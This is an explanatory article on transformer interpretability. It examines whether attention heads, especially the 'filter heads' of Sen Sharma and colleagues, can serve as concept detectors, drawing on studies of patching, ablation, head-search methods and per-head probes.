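# Attention heads as detectors of concepts in text

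## What is an attention head, and in what sense can it detect a concept?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. At every point in a text, a head gives a weight to each piece of text available to it and copies information from those pieces in proportion to the weights. Large models contain hundreds or thousands of heads, and many are selective. Some put nearly all their weight on the previous word, while others give more weight to names or the members of a list. A few appear to give more weight to text with a property that a person could describe, such as being false or expressing a negative opinion. Such a head might serve as a detector, because anyone running the model on a passage could use the head's weights to find whether and where the concept appears, without training a separate system.

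*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) proposes detecting concepts in text with "filter heads", which attend to the items that fit a description in the prompt. For false information and sentiment, the paper gives a few example passages but no accuracy figures. Estimating how well the idea works therefore requires drawing on studies of related tasks, which often measure different parts of a head.

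### From tokens to attention weights

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which work in parallel, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. The heads and the feed-forward network add their results to the vectors they receive, so each token has a running sum, called the residual stream, to which all the layers contribute. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, since the layers have no other way to pass information to one another.

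By the middle layers, the vector at a token holds much more than the identity of a word. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that each vector already contains compressed information from the tokens before it. The vector at the full stop of a sentence can therefore carry information about the whole sentence. A head could hardly respond to a false statement without this information, because falsehood is seldom a property of a single word.

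Heads do the work of moving information between positions. From the residual stream at the current position, a head computes a query state, a vector that encodes what kind of token would match. From each token it can read, it computes a key state, a vector that encodes what that token offers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, gave the rule that turns these vectors into weights:

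softmax(qKᵀ / √d)

Here q is the query state, K is a table with one key state per row, and d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. The product qKᵀ is a list of dot products, one per token, each computed by multiplying the query and key entry by entry and adding up the results. The softmax raises *e* to the power of each number and divides by the total, so the weights are all positive and sum to one. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, so a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

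In a toy head with d = 2, the query state is (2, 0) and three tokens have key states (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The dot products are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives 2.83, 0 and 1.41, whose exponentials are 16.9, 1 and 4.1. Dividing each exponential by their sum, about 22, gives weights of about 0.77, 0.05 and 0.19 (which add up to 1.01 because of rounding). Without the division by √d, the weights would be more sharply split, at about 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. Vaswani and colleagues added this division because dot products tend to grow with d, and they suspected that very large ones would push the softmax into a range where training barely changes anything.

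The weights settle where the head reads. A separate computation settles what it copies. For each token the head multiplies the residual-stream vector by two further learned matrices, usually called the value and output matrices, to get the vector that this token would contribute. It scales each contribution by the token's weight and adds them all up:

head output = Σⱼ aⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

where aⱼ is the weight on token j and xⱼ is that token's vector in the residual stream. The head then adds its output to the residual stream at the position from which the query came, where later layers can use it.

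Suppose the contributions of the three toy tokens, before weighting, are (0.1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 0). The head output is then about (0.64, 0.05). Nearly nine tenths of that 0.64 comes from the third token, even though the first has four times its attention weight. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that attention weights alone leave out the size of the vectors they multiply.

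### Three things to read from a head

We can use a head as a detector by measuring it at any of three places in this computation, but the three are not interchangeable.

The attention pattern is the set of weights after the softmax. It is the easiest reading to display, usually as shading over the text, and it identifies particular tokens. Its weakness is that the weights must sum to one whatever the text contains. If the toy head is given a second passage with key states (0, 0), (−2, 2) and (−1, 1), the dot products are 0, −4 and −2, so no token matches the query. But the gaps between the dot products are the same as before, so the weights are unchanged at 0.77, 0.05 and 0.19.

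Real models soften this problem with attention sinks, tokens that receive the weight when no other token is relevant to a head. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) found that in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 heads, 57 percent of attention on average went to the first token of the sentence. If we add a sink with key state (1.5, 0) to the toy example, it takes 27 percent of the weight in the passage with a match and 86 percent in the passage without one. A pattern that includes the sink can thus carry some information about whether anything matched, but that information is lost if the analyst drops the sink and rescales the remaining weights.

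The query-key score, which is the dot product before the softmax, separates the two toy passages, with a highest score of 4 in one and 0 in the other. However, the softmax depends only on differences between scores within the same text. Adding ten to all of them would not change the model's behaviour, so a score of 4 need not mean the same thing in two different passages.

The head output is the vector that the head writes back. It often contains the most information of these readings, because it includes what earlier layers stored at the tokens the head read. It is also the furthest from a yes-or-no answer, because turning the vector into a number takes a further rule, usually one learned from labelled examples. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of tokens to read from is "completely separable" from the choice of information to copy. A head might attend mostly to false sentences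 and copy something unrelated to their falsehood. It might also spread its attention widely and still write a vector from which a classifier can recover whether the passage was true.

Results for one reading therefore do not carry over to the others. For example, high accuracy from a classifier trained on a head's outputs is not evidence that the head's attention lands on the right sentence. Even the filter-head paper mixes evidence from different readings. Sen Sharma and colleagues measured accuracy for query-key scores on the names of objects, which is a different reading and task from inspecting attention over a passage of prose.

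### Scores, thresholds and measures

A detector here means a score plus a threshold. The detectors of cyber-attack requests that Kramár, Engels and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), compute a number from the model's internal vectors and flag the text if that number exceeds a threshold τ. For an attention head, the number could be the largest attention weight on any sentence, the highest query-key score, or something computed from the head's output. Until someone fixes the score and the threshold, a striking picture of attention is only an observation about a head, and nobody can measure how accurately the head detects a concept.

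Detecting a concept can mean two different tasks. Presence detection is deciding whether a passage contains the concept, and localisation is identifying which sentence or word contains it. The toy head localises well in the passage with a match, but its three weights alone cannot show whether a match is present, because they are identical in both passages. Conversely, a score computed from a single vector at the end of a passage may flag the passage correctly without showing where the concept appears. Tests of localisation often guarantee that the concept appears somewhere in the text, which makes them easier than practical use, where the user does not know whether there is anything to find.

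Accuracy, precision and recall recur in the evidence. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Precision is the share of flagged cases that contain the concept, and recall is the share of cases containing the concept that the detector flags. If 10 of 100 passages contain a false statement and a detector flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly, its precision is 67 percent, its recall 80 percent and its accuracy 94 percent. Accuracy is the least informative of the three here, because a detector that never flagged anything would score 90 percent.

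AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A detector with a high AUROC can still classify text poorly in use, because the user has to pick a threshold, and a threshold chosen on one kind of text may work badly on another.

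Heads also have to be compared with other ways of detecting a concept. The usual alternative inside the model is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors. It multiplies each entry of a vector by a learned number and adds up the results. To score a whole passage, Kramár and colleagues average this sum over all the tokens. The alternative outside the model is an external classifier, a separate model, trained or prompted for the task, that receives only the text. In the prompted form, the user gives a language model an instruction followed by the passage and reads the verdict from its reply. A reply of only yes or no gives no score for ranking passages, so comparisons with such a classifier usually have to use accuracy, precision and recall.

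None of these measures shows whether the model uses the head, so researchers test this by intervening in the computation. In activation patching, they replace an internal vector in one run with the same vector from another run and observe how the model's answer changes. In ablation, they disable a component and see what the model can no longer do. Sen Sharma and colleagues ablate a head by restricting it so that the last token of the prompt can read only from the marker at the start of the text. A head can pass such tests and still be a poor detector if the model depends on it for a task other than the one the user cares about.

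### Attention probes are a different thing

The term "attention probe" sounds like a name for the subject so far, but it refers to a trained classifier. An ordinary linear probe has to reduce many token vectors to one, by averaging them or by taking only the last. An attention probe learns how to weight them. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) gives the formula as

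softmax(Aθ_q)ᵀ Aθ_v

where A is a table of the model's internal vectors, one row per token, and θ_q and θ_v are two vectors that the training procedure fits to labelled examples. The product with θ_q, after the softmax, sets how much each token counts, and the product with θ_v gives the token's vote.

An attention probe resembles a head, including in its use of softmax, but its weights come from a different source. The probe is trained on labels for the concept, and its query stays fixed once training ends. A head gets its matrices from the model's general training, without labels for the concept, and computes a new query from the text, so changing the prompt can change what it matches. The two could easily be confused. For example, *attention probes*, a post from the research group EleutherAI, describes a probe with several sets of weights whose attention fell on gender-related words in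 a dataset of biographies. This result shows which words helped a trained classifier, but not whether any head inside the model attends to them. Results for attention probes therefore belong with those for other trained probes, as a standard against which to judge heads.

### The studies of 2019

"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, reported that many of the model's heads seemed to specialise in the grammar and meaning of sentences, and printed examples. Two years later, several groups studied this specialisation systematically in models that were small by today's standards.

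Vig and Belinkov ran sentences from Wikipedia through GPT-2 small and computed how much of each head's attention went to each part of speech, excluding attention to the first token. One head gave 43 percent of its remaining attention to nouns, compared with a mean of 21 percent across all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, they found a head with more than double the average share. They then ranked 100,000 sentences by the largest attention weight each produced in a given head, and read the top ones. Some heads responded to people, places and dates, and others to acronyms or passive verbs. One head linked commas to the place name just before them, as when a comma separates a city from its state.

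Inspecting the top of a ranking gives a biased picture of a head, because it shows only the cases in which the head responded most strongly. It does not show how often the head failed to respond when a date was present, so it does not measure recall, and it makes precision look higher than it is. Vig and Belinkov also noted that most heads captured several types of pattern, so strong attention from such a head might indicate a date or something else.

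The evidence from BERT, a Google model whose heads can read in both directions, is weaker. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) examined 473 sentences in which annotators had linked a word to its semantic roles, such as the person who feels an emotion. Two of the model's 144 heads gave these links unusually high weight, about 0.2 on average, which the paper calls "limited evidence". After the team trained the model further on tasks such as paraphrase detection, some heads attended more to nouns or to negation words, but this attention was negligible compared with that given to the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the boundaries between its parts.

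Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) tested heads as classifiers in *What Does BERT Look At?*. For each word, they took the other word that received the most attention as the head's answer, with no further training, and compared it with annotated text. The best head for direct objects was right 86.8 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for a rule that always picked a word at a fixed distance. For determiners such as "the", the figures were 94.3 and 51.7 percent. One head reached 65 percent on the harder task of finding an earlier mention of the same person or thing, close to the 69 percent of a simple rule-based system.

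These numbers are impressive for components that nobody trained for the task, and they are the closest the early literature comes to a detector test. But they measure links between pairs of words, and only in sentences where annotators had already marked a link. Clark and colleagues also noticed that when a head's function did not apply, its attention tended to go to BERT's separator token. In the direct-object head, for example, words other than nouns mostly attended there. A presence detector would need this kind of signal. However, they ignored attention to special tokens when grading the heads, so they did not measure how reliably attention to the separator marks the absence of a relation.

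## How do filter heads select the text that fits a description?

The BERT heads that Clark and colleagues tested each did one fixed task, such as linking a verb to its object. A filter head is more flexible because the question in the prompt determines what it matches. Sen Sharma and colleagues studied these heads mainly in Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, by giving it short lists and asking about them. In one prompt, they listed a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, asked for the fruit, and ended with "Answer:". Filter heads are named after the "filter" function in many programming languages, which returns the items in a collection that meet a condition. Programmers call such a condition, for example "is a fruit", a predicate.

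Sen Sharma and colleagues divide the model's work on such a prompt into three stages. First, the model fills in what it knows about each item. Filter heads then select the items that fit the description. Finally, the model turns the selection into the required form of answer, such as a word, a letter or a number.

In the early layers, the model adds information to the vector at "peach", including that a peach is a fruit. The question comes later in the text, so it doesn't affect this step. By the middle layers, the vector at the last token, the colon after "Answer", contains information about the question. Each filter head uses that vector to compute a query state, which encodes the predicate. It also uses each item's vector to compute a key state, which encodes what the item is. The key for "peach" matches the query for "fruit", so the head puts most of its weight on "peach" and copies information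 from there to the colon, where later layers use it to produce the answer.

Suppose the first entry of each key and query stands for "fruit" and the second for "vehicle". (Real heads use many more entries, and a single entry need not stand for anything.) The peach has key (3, 0), the scooter (0, 3) and the pen (0, 0). A query of (2, 0) gives dot products of 6, 0 and 0. After division by √2, the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01. A query of (0, 2) gives the scooter the weight of 0.97 instead. The keys are the same in both cases, so changing the query is enough to change which item the head selects.

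### Moving a query from one prompt to another

If this account is right, moving the query for "fruit" into a prompt about something else should make the model search for fruit there. Sen Sharma and colleagues illustrate this test with two prompts. The source prompt contains a list (a cherry, a knife, pants and an ambulance) and a request for the fruit. The destination prompt contains a different list (a binder, a peach, a watch, a scooter and a phone) and a request for the vehicle. In normal runs, head 19 in layer 35 attends to the cherry and the scooter, respectively. The researchers then reran the destination prompt, replacing this head's query state at the last token with the one from the source prompt. The head's attention moved from the scooter to the peach, even though the request was still for a vehicle.

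Transplanting the query of one head often failed to change the model's answer, because the other filter heads still had queries for "vehicle". The main experiments therefore replaced the queries of 79 heads together, less than 2 percent of the model's heads. An automated search had selected these heads using questions about categories of objects. The causality score is the share of cases in which the model, after the replacement, rates the item that fits the transplanted predicate above every other item in the destination list. For object categories, the score was 0.863 over 512 pairs of prompts. The baseline is about zero, rather than the one in five expected from guessing, because the model still answers "scooter" if the intervention has no effect. Replacing the queries of 79 random heads scored 0.00.

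This score measures how the model's answer changes after an intervention. It is not a detection rate, because a detector would depend on where the heads attend without any intervention. Sen Sharma and colleagues also evaluated only prompts that the model had already answered correctly, but someone using the heads on new text would not know which cases the model gets right.

The effect does not require the source prompt to contain an answer. When the researchers used source prompts that asked for a category with no members in the list, the score was still 0.80. They ran this test because the query might encode an answer rather than a predicate. The original source prompt's answer is "cherry", and a peach is more like a cherry than a scooter is, so a query for "something like a cherry" would produce the same result as a query for the category.

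However, the query contains more than the predicate. In some of the failures, the model chose the item in the same position as the source prompt's answer. If the cherry came first in the source list, for example, the model would choose the binder, the first item in the target list. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging the queries from several versions of each source prompt, with the answer in different positions. This raised causality by 7 to 10 points, and the main scores include this gain. Getting a clean query for a concept would probably require something similar.

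To test the key states, the researchers moved the "fruit" query into the destination prompt as before, but also swapped the peach's key state with that of an item that fitted neither predicate, such as the phone. If the keys hold the meaning that the query matches, the model should now answer "phone". In 78.3 percent of 552 cases, the model chose the item that had received the matching item's key. The test used only single-token items, so it does not show how well this works when the meaning of an item, or of a whole sentence, builds up over many tokens.

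Queries can also be combined by adding them. In the toy example, the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" add up to (2, 2), which matches the peach and the scooter equally and gives each about half the weight, so the sum works as "fruit or vehicle". In Llama-70B, moving the sum of two such queries into a third prompt made the model choose the item that fitted either predicate in 65 percent of cases. Each list had only one such item, so the experiment shows that the sum can preserve both predicates, but not that the model would pick out every match in a list with several.

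It is less clear what filter heads copy once they find a match. When the researchers moved the heads' outputs between prompts that listed the same items in a different order, the probability rose both for the item selected in the source prompt and for whatever item was now in its old position. The heads therefore seem to copy both the item's identity and its position. The researchers call these results "somewhat inconclusive", because filter heads in early layers may instead pass the predicate on to filter heads in later ones.

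### Which descriptions the heads can match

Sen Sharma and colleagues found the 79 heads using questions about categories of objects, so the heads' scores on other subjects show how general they are. They repeated the work in Google's Gemma-2-27B and in two smaller models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, locating a new set of heads in each. The table gives the causality scores. The text below it explains the rows marked "with reminder", and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

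| Predicate | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B | Gemma-9B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 0.863 | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| Profession | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.828 | 0.756 |
| Nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 | – | – |
| Nationality, with reminder | 0.625 | 0.404 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Country of a landmark | 0.576 | 0.410 | – | – |
| Country of a landmark, with reminder | 0.670 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
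| Rhymes with a given word | 0.041 | 0.018 | – | – |

In Llama-70B, the heads do about as well at finding an actor in a list of people as at finding a fruit. The scores are 0.863 and 0.836, a difference small enough to be chance in samples of 512. Scores for nationalities and landmarks are much lower. The model answered 99 percent of the nationality questions and all of the landmark questions correctly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the lower scores.

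A better explanation is that the knowledge is not yet in the items' vectors when the filter heads read them. The model may retrieve a person's nationality only when the prompt makes it relevant. The researchers tested this by adding a reminder before the list, such as "Recall the nationality of these people". The reminder raised Llama-70B's score by 12 points for nationality and 9 for landmarks. Likewise, a filter head can pick out false sentences in prose only if earlier layers have stored something about their truth.

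The filter heads hardly respond to rhymes. The evaluation included only questions that the model answered correctly, so the model must find rhymes in some other way. Attention plots for counting letters and for alphabetical order also lack the usual pattern, so these heads seem to match the meaning of words and not their sound or spelling. In the paper's plots for negated descriptions, simple logic and arithmetic, and finding the odd one out, the same 79 heads do focus on the right item. These plots are examples without scores, so they show that the heads can respond to such descriptions but not how reliably.

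Changes of language and layout make little difference. In Gemma-27B, the researchers moved queries between prompts in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai, and all 25 combinations scored between 0.76 and 0.85. A query from an English prompt worked as well on a Thai list (0.85) as on another English one (0.82). Moving queries between single-line and bulleted lists gave scores of about 0.80 to 0.83. Longer lists also had little effect. Causality in Llama-70B stayed close to 0.8 with seven wrong items in the list, though a list of eight words is still far shorter than most passages someone would want to check.

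Changing the task has a larger effect. Besides picking one item, the researchers had the model pick the letter of a multiple-choice option, pick the first or last match, count the matches, and say whether there was a match. Heads located on one of the four picking tasks mostly worked on the others, with scores of at least 0.70, but heads located on the multiple-choice task transferred less well. Queries transferred less well than heads. Those from prompts asking for the first or last match worked within their own task but poorly on other tasks, which suggests that the query mixes the predicate with the rest of the instruction. If so, two prompts that name the same concept can produce different queries, and a detector's results may depend on how the user words the question.

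The four models give similar results for object categories, and the smaller ones score about as well as the larger ones. But heads and queries transfer somewhat less well between tasks in the smaller models. The researchers suspect that a head in a small model has to serve several purposes, so its query mixes the predicate with other information.

### What the model loses without the heads

Sen Sharma and colleagues also ablated the filter heads to test whether the model depends on them, because moving queries shows only that the heads can change the answer. They located a separate set of heads for each task and used 512 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly before the ablation.

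| Task in Llama-70B | Heads ablated | Accuracy without filter heads | Accuracy without the same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Pick the matching option's letter | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Pick the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Pick the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

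The heads are nearly indispensable for picking an item. Without them, accuracy is 22.5 percent, about what guessing from a list of five would give. Accuracy for multiple-choice letters is 0.4 percent, well below guessing, so the ablation may disrupt the form of the answer as well as the choice.

The last row matters most for detection because its question, "Do you see a kitchen appliance in the list above?", is a very simple form of presence detection. The model answers it almost as well without the 21 heads that the search found for it, and moving those heads' queries also had little effect on its answers. The search may have missed the heads that matter, but the researchers think it more likely that the model checks for presence by some other means. The causal evidence for filter heads is therefore about localisation. A user could still set a threshold on their attention and treat a high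 value as a sign that the concept is present, but that new use would need its own test.

Counting falls in between, with a loss of about 10 points. The intact model counts correctly only 67 percent of the time, and the ablation test left out the prompts that the model got wrong, so this figure covers only the easier cases.

Some of these effects might come from already known kinds of heads. The most familiar kind, induction heads, continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes a second kind, concept induction heads, which attend to the last token of a word and copy the meaning of the whole word. In Llama-2-7B, ablating concept induction heads damaged translation and the production of synonyms but left word-for-word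 copying intact. Ablating ordinary induction heads instead left the model unable to copy nonsense, and it began to paraphrase real sentences when asked to copy them. Function-vector heads, which some of the same researchers identified in earlier work, encode a task that the prompt demonstrates through examples, such as giving the opposite of each word.

Unlike these other heads, filter heads match a description to an item that fits it. The word "fruit" does not appear in the list of objects, so an induction head has no earlier occurrence to find. When Sen Sharma and colleagues moved the queries of 79 heads of each type in Llama-70B, the causality score was 0.00 for induction heads, 0.002 for function-vector heads and 0.08 for concept induction heads. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the researchers had selected the filter heads for their success on this measure. The ablations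 are more convincing. Accuracy at picking an item was 22.5 percent without the filter heads, but stayed at 88.3 percent without the function-vector heads and 98.2 percent without the concept induction heads. The groups also barely overlap, since only seven of the 79 filter heads are function-vector heads and one is a concept induction head.

### When the question comes before the list

All the scores above come from prompts that put the question after the list. Llama-70B is 99.3 percent accurate whether the question comes first or last, but moving queries between two question-first prompts has almost no effect on its answers. In Gemma-27B, the causality score is 0.055 when the question comes first and 0.824 when it comes last.

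The likely reason is that the model can check the items earlier. If "find the fruit" comes before "apple" in the prompt, the model can check whether an apple is a fruit as soon as it processes the word, and store the result in the word's vector. Sen Sharma and colleagues call this stored result an "is_match" flag. At the end of the prompt, the model only has to find the item with the flag. They compare this to eager evaluation in programming, where a program computes a result as soon as it has the inputs, and compare the filter heads' route to lazy evaluation, where the program waits until it needs the result.

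Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this by removing the flags. They replaced each item's vectors, in every layer, with vectors for the same word from a neutral text with no question. The new vectors contained the meaning of "peach" but no information about whether a peach was the answer. Accuracy fell to 46.1 percent when the question came first, but was still 96.1 percent when it came last. The second result also supports the account of filter heads. If item vectors from an unrelated text work nearly as well, they must contain general information about the items, which the model compares with the question only at the end.

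Sen Sharma and colleagues also moved the flag to a wrong item. In one example, the list contains a watch, a peach, a truck, a monkey and a knife, and one prompt asks for the vehicle while another asks for the fruit. They took the monkey's vectors from a run in which the question asked for an animal, and the other items' vectors from runs in which those items did not fit the question, so only the monkey had a flag. With these vectors in place, they copied the vectors at the last two tokens from one prompt into the other, one layer at a time. When they copied an early layer, the model tended to answer "monkey", although neither prompt had asked for an animal. Copying a late layer brought over the other prompt's finished answer. When the question came after the list, replacing the items' vectors made almost no difference.

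The two routes can operate together. Without flags, the model still answered 46 percent of the question-first prompts correctly, which is better than guessing on lists of this length. In Gemma-27B, a query moved from a question-last prompt into a question-first prompt scored 0.412, so a strong query can sometimes override the flags, although it fails more often than it succeeds.

A forum post, *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, argues that flags are unlikely to be the main way in which models answer multiple-choice questions. Its author chose three combinations of Llama models and question domains with at least 90 percent accuracy in both orders, and found that the models used nearly the same attention heads in either order. But the same head could match a predicate in one prompt and find a flagged item in another, so the overlap does not rule out a difference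 in what the heads read. The experiments that removed and moved the flags are more direct evidence that models use them, at least for simple questions about lists. It is less certain how much models rely on flags for the harder questions in ordinary multiple-choice tests.

Anyone using filter heads as detectors should put the question after the text, as Sen Sharma and colleagues do in their false-information examples. This rules out the convenient design of describing what to watch for in an instruction at the start of a conversation. The heads might still attend to the right text with that design, but the evidence that their queries select it would no longer apply.

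The effect of word order also makes the narrow range of prompts a concern. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that they studied only six tasks, and that their fixed templates may have favoured one strategy over others that the model would use elsewhere. They looked at four models from two families, and models from other families may not have such heads. They judged each answer by its first token, which excludes tasks with longer answers. Most of the scores come from a single trial of 512 examples, so sampling alone could move them by three or four points in either direction, but this is too little to erase the contrast between object categories and rhymes, or between the two positions of the question. A larger uncertainty is that none of these experiments tested whether heads that select a word from a short list work the same way on sentences in ordinary prose.

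## How are the heads that respond to a concept found?

Llama-3.3-70B has about 5,000 attention heads, too many to check by looking at attention plots. To find the few that respond to a concept, researchers usually start with examples whose right answers they already know, use them to score each head, and keep the heads that score highest. Some methods score where a head attends, some score its output, and others score how the model's answer changes when researchers interfere with the head. A head that scores well by one method may score badly by another, so the choice of method matters for a detector.

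### Scoring where a head attends

The most direct method is to measure how much of a head's attention falls on the right item. Sen Sharma and colleagues do this with what they call the FilterScore. They give the model a list in which exactly one item fits the description, and record each head's attention from the last token of the prompt. An item such as "air fryer" can take up several tokens, so they add up the weights on all of its tokens. The score is then:

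FilterScore = attention on the matching item − attention on the most attended wrong item

Suppose the question asks for a fruit, and a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the peach, 0.10 on the scooter and 0.05 on each of three other items. (The rest goes to other parts of the prompt.) Its FilterScore is the weight on the peach minus the largest weight on a wrong item, or 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. A head that gives every item the same weight scores zero, and so does a head that puts 0.45 on the peach and 0.45 on the pen. Subtracting the average weight on the wrong items instead would give this last head a score well above zero, even though it attends equally to the peach and the pen.

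The FilterScore takes little compute, because a single ordinary run of the model produces every head's attention weights. The researcher has to know which item is the right one, so using the score for false statements would require passages with the false sentence already marked. In Llama-70B, the heads with the strongest scores were in a range of middle layers.

The FilterScore does not measure whether a head affects the answer, and it undervalues heads that send most of their attention to a sink. For example, a head that puts 0.04 of its attention on the peach and 0.001 on each other item scores only 0.039, even though it gives the peach forty times as much attention as any other item and might localise fruit very well.

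### Patching one head at a time

Activation patching measures a head's effect on the answer directly. In the fruit-and-vehicle test, the target is the peach, the item that fits the transplanted query. The researchers measure the change in the target's logit, the raw score that the model gives a possible next token before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

indirect effect = target's logit with the head's query replaced − target's logit in a normal run

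Sen Sharma and colleagues use logits because they respond more linearly to an intervention than probabilities do. A probability near zero or one hardly changes, even when the underlying logit changes a lot.

Head 19 in layer 35, the head in the earlier example, has the largest effect in Llama-70B. Replacing its query raised the target's logit by 3.55 on average, compared with 1.35 for the next head. Many of the 79 filter heads raised it by less than 0.1 when patched alone, and a few lowered it slightly.

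The heads can still be important despite these small effects, because the unpatched filter heads counteract the change. Models also have backup mechanisms, in which some components compensate for a change in another. Suppose a model answers "scooter" as long as either of two heads selects it. Together the two heads decide the answer, but patching either one alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero and a ranking by individual effects would miss them.

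The method also takes a lot of compute because each head needs its own run. Testing every head in Llama-70B on a single pair of prompts takes about 5,000 runs.

### Learning which heads to patch together

To get around this problem, Sen Sharma and colleagues search for a group of heads that change the answer together. They give each head a mask value *m*, which is 1 if they patch the head and 0 if they leave it alone. The head then uses the query

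q = m · q_source + (1 − m) · q_destination

and a training procedure adjusts the mask values of all the heads jointly, using 1,024 examples. It minimises the following loss:

loss = −(target's logit) + (average logit of the other items) + λ · (sum of the mask values)

The first two terms lower the loss when a mask raises the target above the other items in the list. The last term adds the weight λ to the loss for each head in the mask, which keeps the group small. With λ set to 0.02, 79 heads add 1.58 to the loss. Including a head lowers the total loss only if it widens the target's lead over the average of the other items by more than 0.02 logits.

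The researchers tried values of λ between 0 and 1, and 0.02 worked best. It selected the 79 heads used in the main experiments. Smaller values included heads that added noise, and larger values excluded heads that mattered. The researchers tuned λ only on Llama-70B and used the same value for the other models, so it may not be the best value for them. In Gemma-9B, it selected 42 heads.

To compare the three methods, the researchers took 79 heads from each and measured causality on the same 512 examples. The learned mask scored highest, which is a reason to prefer it for changing the model's answer. But the comparison favours the mask, because it was trained for almost the same thing that the causality score measures. Heads with a high FilterScore might work as well or better for a detector that reads attention. Sen Sharma and colleagues did not test this, but they noticed that the combined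 attention of the 79 heads consistently fell on the matching item. This is encouraging because the search did not use attention.

The learned mask can also select parts of the model that lower the scores. In one experiment, the researchers learned a mask over smaller components of each head's query-key computation instead of over whole heads. Each component compares one direction in the vector at the current token with one direction in the vector at an earlier token. The selected components had a causality of 0.627 for object categories and 0.420 for professions. When the researchers removed the components from layer 52 onwards, these scores rose to 0.811 and 0.773. The search had evidently picked up late-layer components that interfered with the rest, especially for professions, which were not in its training examples. Keeping only the components inside the known filter heads gave 0.766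 and 0.752, so whole heads seem to be a reasonable unit to search for.

This kind of search returns a group of heads whether or not the model depends on them, as it did for presence detection. Anyone using a learned mask therefore has to test the group on new examples.

The token at which a detector reads the heads also matters. When searching for the heads, the researchers patched queries only at the final colon, but most of their causality scores come from patching both "Answer" and the colon, in case the model starts locating the match one token early. Patching only the colon reduced causality for object categories from 0.863 to 0.819, so most of the effect remains at that last token, where the researchers also recorded attention.

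### Training a probe on each head

Another approach is to test which heads' outputs carry information about the concept. Researchers run the model on labelled texts and save each head's output, usually at the last token. They then train a separate linear probe on each head's outputs to predict the labels, and rank the heads by how well their probes do on validation texts held out from training. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues used this procedure in Inference-Time Intervention, a method for making a model's answers more truthful.

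Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, used per-head probes to grade student essays. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so they trained 1,024 probes for every quality they wanted to grade. They fitted each probe with ridge regression, which has an exact solution:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here each row of X is the head's output for one essay, and y contains the human grades. The matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and λ, set to 0.01, keeps the weights from becoming extreme. This λ is unrelated to the one in the learned mask. The formula gives the probe w in one step, so most of the computation is running the model once per essay.

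Chi and colleagues tested the probes on essays written for a task that was absent from the training data. They measured agreement with human graders on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The best heads in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B averaged 0.654, compared with 0.597 for the best earlier grading system in the comparison. But they picked those heads using the test essays, and they acknowledge that the comparison therefore does not show that their method is better.

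Choosing the head with the most accurate probe can make a useless head look good. Suppose 1,024 probes guess at random whether each of 100 texts contains a concept, and half of the texts do. A typical probe gets 50 right, but the best will probably get about 66 right by luck. Real probes are not independent, so the figure would differ. The remedy is to train the probes on one set of texts, choose a head using another and measure its accuracy on a third.

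Per-head probes are also poor at identifying specialized heads. Chi and colleagues found that the outputs of most heads could distinguish good essays from bad ones, and that the middle layers often did better than the lowest layers. This is unsurprising, since every head reads from a residual stream that already contains a lot of information about the text. A high-ranking head may be passing on information that many other heads also have, and its probe doesn't show which sentence that information came from.

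In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier on the outputs of all the heads together to find heads involved in eight functions, such as retrieving information from the text, recalling knowledge and doing arithmetic. They split 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one function, and trained the classifier to predict the function from the heads' outputs while the model answered. To score a head, they multiplied its output by the gradient of the classifier's score, which measures how much the score would change if the output changed slightly. A head scores highly if its output is large in directions that strongly affect the classifier's score.

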